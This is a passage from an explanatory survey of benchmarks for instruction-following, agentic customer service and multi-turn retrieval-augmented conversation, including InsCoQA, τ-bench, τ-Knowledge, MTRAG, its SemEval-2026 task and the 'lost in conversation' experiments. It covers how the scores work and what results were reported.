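| 1, 2, 3, 4, then baking powder | 100% | 4 of 4 | No |
| 1, 2, 4 | 75% | 3 of 4 | No, there is no cornstarch |

Measuring order doesn't catch the wrong step in the third row, because the step comes after the right ones and the score is divided only by the length of the reference list. Dividing by the length of the model's list as well would lower the score, since only four of its five steps match. Neither measure accounts for which steps matter most, so forgetting the cornstarch lowers the score by 25 points, the same as forgetting to sift.

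These results assume that the judge follows the formula exactly. In practice, a judge might still mark down a wrong order or a harmful step, especially in the 1-to-10 rating of the ordinary answer, which has no formula. That would make the score more sensible but less predictable.

The order of steps is also more flexible than these measures require. A cook can chop the onions before or after the potatoes, but an answer that doesn't match the reference order still gets a lower score on longest common subsequence. Anika and Miah tried to avoid this by using a language model to select recipes that require a strict order, which cut 5,000 recipes to 1,740. Even so, their example recipe, for an apple and cheese casserole, lists "serves 4-6" as its last step.

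### What combining sources demands

InsCoQA differs from most earlier tests mainly in that its answers are supposed to draw on several documents. This creates problems that rarely arise with a single passage.

Sources may conflict. Suppose one post says to bake a cake at 180°C for 30 minutes and another says 160°C for 45. Either recipe may work, but combining the first temperature with the second time will burn the cake. Wu and colleagues expect models to find what the documents have in common, which gives no guidance when the documents disagree. The reference answer contains whichever version GPT-4 chose, so a model that reasonably chose the other may get no credit for that step.

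A step that appears in only one post is another difficulty, because it could be optional or a necessary one that the other writers forgot. Chang and colleagues give the example of selling a share in an apartment. The reference says to notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days in case they want to buy the share. One of the tested models gave a fluent answer that left out the wait. The answer includes four of the five reference steps, so its completion rate would be about 80%, but the judge rightly recorded a critical failure.

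The right order of steps is harder to work out when the rules are in different places. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank in which a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the dispute has to be settled first. Many of the AI systems they tested did the two tasks in the order the customer mentioned them.

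Conditions can change the answer entirely. Another of the bank's customers has lost a wallet and asks to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean it should be cancelled instead. InsCoQA largely avoids such cases. Wu and colleagues write that it includes steps that depend on the user's input, but they instructed GPT-4 to keep only queries whose answer does not vary with the situation. In this respect InsCoQA is less demanding than ShARC, from 2018.

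### Scores on procedures in 2026

*StepBench*, published in October 2026, separates the ways a procedure can go wrong. Rahmani and colleagues took 6,885 procedures from wikiHow and tested 12 models, two of them in two settings. The models get no documents, so the test measures what they know about tasks and how well they check a list of steps.

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 78.8% | Gemini 3 Flash |
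| Choose a missing step from four options | 78.2% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Find the step that belongs to another procedure | 71.1% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Write the whole procedure | 92.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The first four scores are the percentage of answers that are exactly right. For the last two, a small judge model checks for critical failures, as in *How2Everything*. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 82.5% of 200 examples.

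Models are weakest at putting steps in order, and they do worse as procedures get longer. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Anika and Miah had found the same trend in 2025 with smaller models. The share of steps that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini put in the right position fell from 73% for recipes with six steps to 56% for those with eight.

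GPT-5.6 Sol writes a valid procedure 92.1% of the time but restores the order of only 63.0%, partly because the ordering task accepts just one answer, while the judge accepts a different order if the procedure still includes the necessary actions. The reference order is also sometimes wrong, and human annotators accepted only 81.5% of a sample of 200 of the edited procedures. The 63.0% score therefore makes the model look more likely to mislead somebody than it is, and the 92.1% depends on a judge that is wrong about one time in six.

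Models may also have seen these wikiHow articles in training. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 procedures from articles created in 2026. With the two sets matched for subject and length, the average score on the newer procedures was 8.3 points lower for ordering and 16.2 points lower for writing whole procedures. The ranking of the models barely changed, which the researchers took as a sign that memorisation had limited influence. The lower scores are stronger evidence of memorisation, though the researchers point out that the two sets also differ in how they were put together.

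These results make it more important that InsCoQA's completion rate can't detect ordering mistakes. The benchmark's reference lists average 6.5 steps, long enough for good models to make such mistakes.

### A test with a human score

InsCoQA has no human score, so it is unclear whether a careful person would score above or below 91%. Sun, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested people in *LoCt-Instruct*, but on a different kind of task.

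LoCt-Instruct has 271 items, each with a chain of linked questions. In one chain, a jewellery maker is asked where she found her sea glass, why it is a good material, how she uses it in her designs, and how she designs a piece. GPT-4o chose and ordered the requests from an existing collection, and a smaller OpenAI model wrote the dialogue and three wrong options for every right answer. The options for the whole chain go into a single pool, so a chain of four questions has 16 options. An exact match requires the right choice for every question in the chain.

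| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4o, with one example and step-by-step reasoning | 0.653 | 0.882 |
| QwQ-32B, with one example and step-by-step reasoning | 0.524 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.258 | 0.603 |

(The introduction to the paper gives 0.642 as the models' exact match.) GPT-4o's choices were slightly more accurate than people's overall, but it completed fewer chains without an error, so people's mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer chains. Sun and colleagues suggest that a person who misunderstands one question tends to get the later ones wrong too, while a model treats the questions more independently.

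The human score comes from two graduate students who answered 25 items each and together got 13 of the 50 wrong. With a sample this small, the true score could plausibly be from about 62% to 86%, so GPT-4o's nine-point deficit may be due to chance. Nine of the 13 mistakes were on specialist subjects such as medicine and physics, and the students could not look anything up.

The "instructions" in LoCt-Instruct are requests to the model, such as to summarise or explain something, rather than steps for a person to carry out. Its human score therefore doesn't show how well people would do on InsCoQA.

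### Checking the result instead of the text

The surest way to test instructions is to follow them and see what happens. That is impractical for cake flour but possible for tasks on a computer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used this approach for customer service. (The first character is the Greek letter tau, and the benchmark has nothing to do with Kendall's measure.)

The benchmark tests an agent, a language model that can take actions through software tools. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks to a customer played by GPT-4. There are 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. At the end of the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer any required information.

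In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow one return or exchange for each delivered order. The agent succeeds if it changes the database only by returning the bottle and its messages include 54.04 and 41.64.

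This method addresses several weaknesses of counting steps. The agent can take any route that leads to the right outcome. Doing steps in the wrong order lowers the score only when it causes harm, and an unnecessary change to the database counts as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark partly because the comparison involves no subjective grading.

It can still miss a breach of the rules. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might process a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires, yet end with a correct database.

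GPT-4o was the best model in 2024, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts are both successes, so pass^2 is 50%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. That is poor for a customer service agent, though far above the 2% it would have scored with the same 61.2% chance on every task. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

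When the policy was removed, GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 points, so it was mostly relying on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules about baggage and cabin classes are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

A follow-up, τ²-bench, comes closer to testing how well an agent gives instructions. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as in technical support. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that the agent has to guide the customer through the steps needed, so bad instructions can lead to a bad outcome.

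Shi and colleagues' *τ-Knowledge* adds a simulated bank's 698 documents, which cover products, policies and procedures and total about 195,000 tokens. Its 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents each, compared with InsCoQA's four posts, and the agent has to find the documents itself. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents, so an agent that fails to find the right page cannot complete the task.

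| Setting | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Average of all models | About 2% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | About 12% |
| The agent searches for documents | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% |
| Only the necessary documents in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% |

The first row is the check that InsCoQA lacks, and it shows that models can't complete these tasks from general knowledge. The last row is closest to InsCoQA's conditions because the agent has the right documents from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% when it had to search for the documents. Supplying them added 15 points, but it still failed 60% of the tasks, so most of the difficulty lies in applying the documents rather than finding them.

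Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures by cause. About 14.5% came from products and rules that depend on one another. For example, when a customer wanted the savings account with the best interest rate, many agents recommended one whose rate rises with a particular credit card, although another account paid more without the card. About 5% came from doing things in the wrong order, 4% from believing a customer's claims without checking them, and 23% from inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions.

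The simulation is not a perfect substitute for real customers, but it seems to cause few of the failures. Two annotators reviewed 194 conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to prevent success. The scores date from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

InsCoQA and *τ-Knowledge* both test procedures that come from several documents. Even when the documents are supplied, the best scores are 91% on InsCoQA and 40% on *τ-Knowledge*. The gap reflects scoring as well as difficulty. InsCoQA gives credit for every step that matches, while *τ-Knowledge* gives credit only if the whole task ends correctly. Tasks in *τ-Knowledge* need 9.5 actions on average, and an agent that got each of 9.5 actions right 91% of the time, with errors falling at random, would complete only about 41% of the tasks.

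## Testing search and answer together over whole conversations

A single score for a system that searches and answers can mislead. A wrong answer may come from the search or from the reading, so Shi and colleagues tested AI systems on their simulated bank both with and without the right documents supplied. The model may also answer correctly from its training, even if the search found nothing useful.

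The usual remedy is to score the search alone, the answer alone (with the correct passages supplied), and the two together. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) did this with conversations people held with a working system.

### Conversations with a live system

In OR-QuAC, the questions existed before anyone searched the collection. IBM's researchers instead had trained annotators search as they went. Each turn of an MTRAG conversation had four steps:

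1. The annotator writes a question, starting from a supplied seed question on the first turn.
2. Elser, a search model from the company Elastic, finds passages, and the language model Mixtral 8x7B writes a reply from them.
3. The annotator removes poor passages and searches for better ones.
4. The annotator corrects the reply and labels the question.

Annotators changed 92% of the system's replies, and each new question follows from the corrected reply. They then reviewed 126 conversations and kept 110, which average 7.7 turns. Each conversation uses one of four collections.

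| Collection | Contents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| CLAPNQ | Wikipedia pages | 183,408 |
| Cloud | Technical documentation from a cloud computing provider | 72,442 |
| FiQA | Forum posts about personal finance | 61,022 |
| Govt | American government and military web pages | 49,607 |

Each of the 842 turns is a separate test item. The system receives the gold history, as in CoQA and QuAC. Reference answers average 97 words, compared with 2.7 in CoQA. A conversation draws on about 17 different passages.

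Annotators labelled each question as answerable, partly answerable or unanswerable from the collection. About 15% are partly answerable or unanswerable. Annotators also marked later questions as follow-ups or as requests to clarify an earlier answer, and recorded the kind of information each question sought, such as a fact, a comparison or an explanation. Ten turns are remarks such as "Thank you", which the researchers left out of the scoring.

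### Finding the passages

Katsis and colleagues measured search by recall, the share of the correct passages that appear in the top five results. They searched both with the latest question as typed and with a version that a language model had rewritten to stand alone.

| Search method | Question as typed | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 20% | 25% |
| BGE-base (dense retriever) | 30% | 37% |
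| Elser | 49% | 52% |

Rewriting helped every method. Searching with the whole conversation did worse than searching with only the latest question, often because it kept returning the same passages. Elser's lead is probably overstated, since the annotators had chosen many of the correct passages from Elser's results.

With rewritten questions, Elser found 89% of the correct passages on the first turn but only 47% on later turns. Dependence on earlier turns explains little of this drop. Only 120 of the 675 later questions depend on earlier turns, and Elser's recall on them was 42%, compared with 48% on later questions that stand alone.

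The first questions may have been easier to search for because they came from existing question sets or from documents the researchers had picked out, while later ones arose from the conversation itself. The drop reflects how the annotators built the conversations as well as any difficulty in following them.

### Writing the answer

The researchers tested nine language models on the 426 items that have at most two correct passages. Each model answered with the correct passages alone, with the correct passages plus enough search results to make five, and with just the top five search results. Three automatic scores, each from 0 to 1, measured the answers:

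- **Overlap** combines three measures of how closely the answer matches the wording and meaning of the reference answer and the passages.
- **Judge score** is the median verdict of several LLM judges, which compare the answer with the reference.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far the passages support the answer's claims, without using the reference.

Declining an unanswerable question earns 1, and answering it earns 0. Declining a question that has an answer also earns 0.

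IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the web page for a contest based on the benchmark, combines the three scores with a harmonic mean:

combined score = 3 ÷ (1/overlap + 1/judge + 1/faithfulness)

The lowest of the three scores affects the combined score most. Given the correct passages, GPT-4o scored 0.46, 0.73 and 0.69, which gives a combined score of 0.60.

| Answers from | Correct passages | Top five search results |
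|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The best models' judge scores fell by 0.07 when search results replaced the correct passages, and irrelevant passages caused part of that drop. GPT-4o scored 0.73 with only the correct passages, 0.68 when irrelevant passages were added, and 0.66 with search results alone. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.70, 0.68 and 0.63 in the same three settings, so it lost more from missing passages than from extra ones.

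The human answers also score lower with search results, although the answers are the same. Their faithfulness falls from 0.86 to 0.67 because the measure compares them with passages that the annotators did not use. GPT-4o's faithfulness in the same setting is 0.65, so the measure hardly separates its answers from the human ones.

Almost all the models did better on first turns than on later ones, and their scores fell sharply on unanswerable questions. GPT-4o chose correctly between answering and declining on 89% of the items. That may be only slightly better than never declining, which would be right 87% of the time if all 55 of the benchmark's unanswerable questions are among the 426 items. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, declined too often and chose correctly on only 71%.

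### Agreement with human graders

Katsis and colleagues had people grade answers by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the original annotators on 159 items, with three graders for each. The graders rated from 1 to 4 how faithful, appropriate, natural and complete each answer was, and compared the answers in pairs.

| Answers from | Combined rating (1 to 4) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.8 | 59.3% |
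| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 | 47.4% |

These results cover the 152 questions with at least a partial answer. People preferred the human answers, but by much less than the automatic scores of 0.89 and 0.60 suggest, mainly because two of the three automatic scores compare an answer with the reference. The human answer is itself the reference, so it scores well, while a good answer in different words loses points.

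The automatic scores also agreed only weakly with the graders' preferences. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking, the correlation was 0.33 for the judge score, 0.24 for overlap and 0.01 for faithfulness. An answer can stick to its sources and still leave out most of what the user wanted. The faithfulness score did correlate well with the graders' own ratings of faithfulness, so it does measure that one quality. Scores for separate qualities generally had correlations above 0.33, though none of the correlations was higher than 0.69.

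Checking each part of an answer separately may give better measures. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) presents Q-CARE, which splits a question into parts and checks whether the answer covers them and whether the sources support the answer's claims. A larger judge model agreed with MTRAG's human ratings of faithfulness and completeness better than a smaller one did in six of eight comparisons.

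### The 2026 extension

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the kinds of questions that were hard in the first benchmark. It takes one turn from each of 666 new conversations and adds collections of web pages from banks and telephone companies. Unanswerable and partly answerable questions make up 28% of the new items, and only 8% of the items are first turns. Among the questions used to test search, 45.7% depend on earlier turns, up from 17.7% in the first benchmark.

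The set also includes underspecified questions, which have several reasonable interpretations. In one example, the user asks about a fast food chain in the United States without making clear which one. A good reply lists the possibilities or asks which one the user means.

Rosenthal and colleagues told models to ask for more information when a question was unclear, but the models usually picked a plausible meaning and answered. Scores were also lower when a user questioned or misunderstood the previous answer than when the user simply asked for more. However, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-V3 often responded that they did not know, which none of the models in the first study had done well.

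Rewriting helped more on the new questions, raising Elser's recall from 39% to 52% on those that depend on the conversation history and from 40% to 46% on the others. The bank and telephone pages were the hardest to search, with recall of 32% and 39%, compared with 52% on the original four collections. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this is because different companies have near-identical pages about products such as checking accounts.

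### The SemEval contest

MTRAG was also the basis for a task at SemEval-2026, an annual set of contests in language processing. Teams could enter search, answering from the correct passages, or the full system. The contest measured search by nDCG@5, which rewards placing correct passages near the top. A correct passage in position r earns

1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)

so first place earns 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. The sum is divided by the best possible sum. If a question has two correct passages and the system ranks them first and third, it scores 1.5 ÷ 1.63, or 0.92.

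| Track | Teams | Strongest baseline | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 38 | 0.480 | 0.578 |
| Answering from correct passages | 26 | 0.639 | 0.783 |
| Search and answering together | 29 | | 0.586 |

These were the best contest scores for each track. The search track uses nDCG@5 and the other two use the combined score, so the search score is not comparable with the others.

The winning search system relied on rewriting questions. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, had a language model write five versions of each question, searched with all of them, and merged the results. They used only one search model, Elser, and found that varying the question helped more than varying the search model. Using Elser may also have helped, since the original annotators had used it.

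*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026), the third-placed team's paper, reports how much each step added. Searching with only the last question scored 0.346 on the training questions. Cleaning the collection and allowing longer inputs added only 0.005. Rewriting added 0.064, a second search model that matches words added 0.052, and a model that re-sorted the results added 0.023, bringing the score to 0.490. On the test questions, most of the team's very low scores came from missing the correct passages altogether, and these failures were concentrated after the fifth turn.

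Meng and Ilvovsky, though, came third in search but fifteenth with the full system. Athanasiou and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle in the full system was judging whether a question could be answered, rather than finding passages.

The answering track made that judgement far too easy. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), who won the track, found that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Their system gave a fixed "I don't have an answer" reply whenever the passages were missing, and so scored perfectly on 19% of the 507 test items. In real use, a search nearly always returns something, so the system has to recognise when none of it helps.

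For the other questions, seven language models wrote answers and GPT-4o mini chose the one that best matched the passages. This ensemble scored 0.785 on answerable questions, against 0.782 for the best single model. That 0.003 lead cannot account for much of the ensemble's overall lead of 0.035, although Bondarenko and colleagues cite it as proof that the shortcut did not drive their success. On underspecified questions the ensemble scored 0.367, slightly below the best single model, because GPT-4o mini tended to choose confident answers over requests for clarification.

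The harmonic mean can also rank systems differently than a user might. The full system in Elchafei, Emam and colleagues' *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) scored 0.65 on the LLM judge's measure, higher than Meng and Ilvovsky's 0.60. But its combined score was 0.32, compared with Meng and Ilvovsky's 0.53, because its faithfulness score was 0.27.

### Conversations made from existing text

The cost of skilled annotators limits a benchmark's size. CORAL (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this cost by deriving 8,000 conversations from Wikipedia automatically. A program picks a path through an article's headings, and a language model turns each heading into a conversational question. The text under the heading becomes the reference answer, and the sources it cites become the passages to find. CORAL scores systems on finding passages, writing answers and citing the right sources.

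This method gives CORAL about 70 times as many conversations as MTRAG, and answers that people wrote for real readers. But no user asked the questions, and their order comes from an article's outline rather than from a person reacting to the last answer. Every question also starts from a heading that has text beneath it, so the method does not naturally produce unanswerable questions.

Katsis and colleagues made a direct comparison by generating a second set of 200 conversations automatically from MTRAG's four collections.

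| | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Different relevant passages per conversation | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Words per question | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Words per answer | 97.2 | 72.4 |

The generated conversations moved around the collection much less. When the researchers asked for more turns, the questions became repetitive and the answers were more likely to include invented facts. Questions meant to be unanswerable often had at least a partial answer. Every model also scored higher for faithfulness on the generated set, which suggests it was easier, although the measure may favour generated text.

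CORAL is built from human-written articles, so it should avoid some of these faults, especially invented answers. It is good for training systems and for comparing search methods on large samples. MTRAG is better for testing how a system handles awkward questions, but it has so few conversations that its scores for particular kinds of question are imprecise.

### Simple and elaborate search methods

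The contest winners combined several techniques. To help judge how much complexity a system needs, the table compares the eight search methods in Alushi and colleagues' February 2026 experiment with Llama 3 8B. It gives each method's average F1 score across the eight datasets.

| Method | What it does | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The model answers from memory | 25.8 |
| Query rewriting | Rewrites the question before searching | 29.0 |
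| Summarisation | Summarises the passages it finds | 31.0 |
| Summaries plus passages | Adds the summaries to the full passages | 33.7 |
| HyDE with reranking | Combines two of the methods below | 34.3 |
| Basic search | Dense retrieval with the question | 35.0 |
| Hybrid search | Adds word matching to dense retrieval | 36.9 |
| Reranking | Re-sorts the results with a second model | 38.7 |
| HyDE | Searches with a made-up answer | 38.9 |
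| Correct passage | No search needed | 52.1 |

Alushi and colleagues concluded that straightforward methods beat complicated ones, and the averages mostly support this. Four of the five more elaborate methods did worse than basic search, and combining HyDE with reranking did worse than using either alone. But HyDE ranked first, and it is one of the elaborate methods because it needs an extra call to a language model.

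The best method also depended on the dataset. Reranking was best on QuAC, on CoQA and on questions about Wikipedia tables, where basic search often returned the right passage somewhere in its results. On TopiOCQA and INSCIT, where HyDE came first, basic search found so little that the model did slightly better with no search. DoQA's forum questions come with only 395 texts to search, and the top three methods scored within a point of each other.

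The contest's evidence for rewriting is stronger than this comparison's evidence against it, because rewriting here barely changed which passages the search found. The overall result may also not hold for stronger search models, because Alushi and colleagues used a small dense retriever, which leaves more room for reranking to help.

### Revealing a task piece by piece

Scores often fall on later turns, as they do in MTRAG. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score from an LLM judge fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. But the later questions may be harder in themselves. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers need to give a model the same task with and without one.

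Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a way to do this. They took 600 instructions from existing single-turn tests and split each into pieces. One is a problem about a boy called Jay who is making snowballs, and its pieces arrive one per turn:

1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
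4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, a model may well reply "3 hours". The fifth piece changes the answer to 5 hours, because eight melt each hour, leaving only 12. A model that keeps its first calculation will get this wrong, although it would easily solve the problem if given the full problem at once.

A language model played the user and rephrased each piece to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so models could make several attempts in conversation but only one when they received the whole task. Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message, to check that splitting the task had not lost information. They ran every task ten times with each of 15 models. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

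| Task | Full instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Choosing software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models, scores were 39% lower when the instruction was given in pieces over a conversation than when it was given in full. They were only 5% lower when the pieces were given together in one list, so rewording explains little of the drop. Strong models lost as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

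In conversation, the models lost more consistency than ability. Laban and colleagues measured ability as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The same model could solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, with an average gap of 50 points between good and bad runs. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' writing made little difference, because a small early change in wording can send the conversation in another direction.

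The researchers identified four causes:

- Models offer a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with guesses.
- They build on their own earlier wrong answers, which makes later answers longer and more muddled.
- They give too much weight to the first and last turns and neglect the middle ones.
- They write long replies, whose assumptions they later confuse with what the user said.

Adding a final message that repeated every piece of the instruction raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 with the full instruction. Repeating all the earlier pieces on every turn raised the average only to 65.3.

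One objection is that real users do not reveal information in such small pieces. Laban and colleagues tested this on 31 instructions with two models and found that splitting an instruction into only two pieces was enough to cause the drop in performance. They also think their simulation is easier than real conversation, because the simulated user always ends up supplying everything the model needs. However, a real user might notice an early mistake and point it out, which the simulated user was not designed to do.

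The experiment also explains why a model can do well on CoQA and still get lost in Laban's conversations. Every CoQA question has a complete answer, and the gold history replaces the model's earlier answers with correct ones. In Laban's conversations, one answer depends on all the turns, and the model's earlier replies stay in the history, including any mistakes.

### Newer models, and search added

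The drop persists in models from 2026. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a rerun with five models, all of which did worse in conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for OpenAI's Luna, 0.164 for Grok, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek and 0.224 for Qwen.

Losses can be safely compared only within each study, because the two set-ups evidently differ. GPT-4o lost about 0.31 in the original 2025 experiment, averaged over the five tasks that the rerun discusses, but only 0.193 in the rerun. Within the rerun, Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which might suggest progress.

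Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, extended the method to systems that search. They split 750 questions that require linking several facts into clues, and tested ten language models with seven search methods and without search. A clue might say that a show "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", a character in *Family Guy*. The system has to identify that person before it can use the later clues.

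Answer scores fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. An LLM judge, used with three of the models, confirmed that the drop was not due only to wording. The table splits the loss in F1 points into the part due to rewording the question as a list of clues and the part due to spreading those clues over several turns. Negative numbers are gains.

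| Search method | Lost by rewording | Lost by spreading over turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

BM25 depends on exact words, so rewording cut its share of correct passages in the top five from 45.6% to 18.6%. Spreading the clues over several turns then helped, because the system searched again on every turn and could find what it had missed. HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out the names in a question before searching, and conversational wording hardly affects it.

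Systems gave worse answers in conversation than with the full question, even though they found more of the correct passages. Over a whole conversation, they found 61.0% of the correct passages when they searched with only the latest message, compared with 56.7% when they searched with the full question. Even when both versions of a question had led to all the correct passages, the answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower, because the models did not combine the evidence they had.

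The loss varied widely between models. Luna had the highest scores in both settings and lost 5.4 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its answers became almost twice as inconsistent from run to run. A final message repeating all the clues eliminated the loss for the methods that extract names or keywords first and reduced it for the others.

### Many sources without a conversation

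A question can be difficult without any conversation. MoNaCo (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,315 single questions that need dozens of documents and sometimes hundreds of intermediate steps. One asks whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. The question is unambiguous, but the system has to list the parties, classify each one, find its leader and count. The best model scored 61.2 out of 100. Models lost points mainly by leaving out items and inventing others.

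MoNaCo tests complete requests whose evidence is scattered, while most tasks in Laban's experiment give the request in pieces and need little or no outside evidence. MTRAG combines both difficulties, so a low score on a late turn could come from either.

Handa and Azad's results allow a rough comparison of the two effects because some of their questions come from MuSiQue, which groups questions by how many facts must be linked to answer them. The table shows averages over ten models and seven search methods.

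| Facts to link | Full question (F1) | Clues over several turns (F1) | Lost in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 29.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 |

Raising the number of facts a question required from two to four halved the score, from 40 to 20, while splitting a question across turns lowered it by only 2 to 6 points. For these questions, combining evidence was much harder than following the conversation. But the three groups contain different questions, and a score that starts at 20 has less room to fall, so conversation may matter more on hard questions than the last column suggests.
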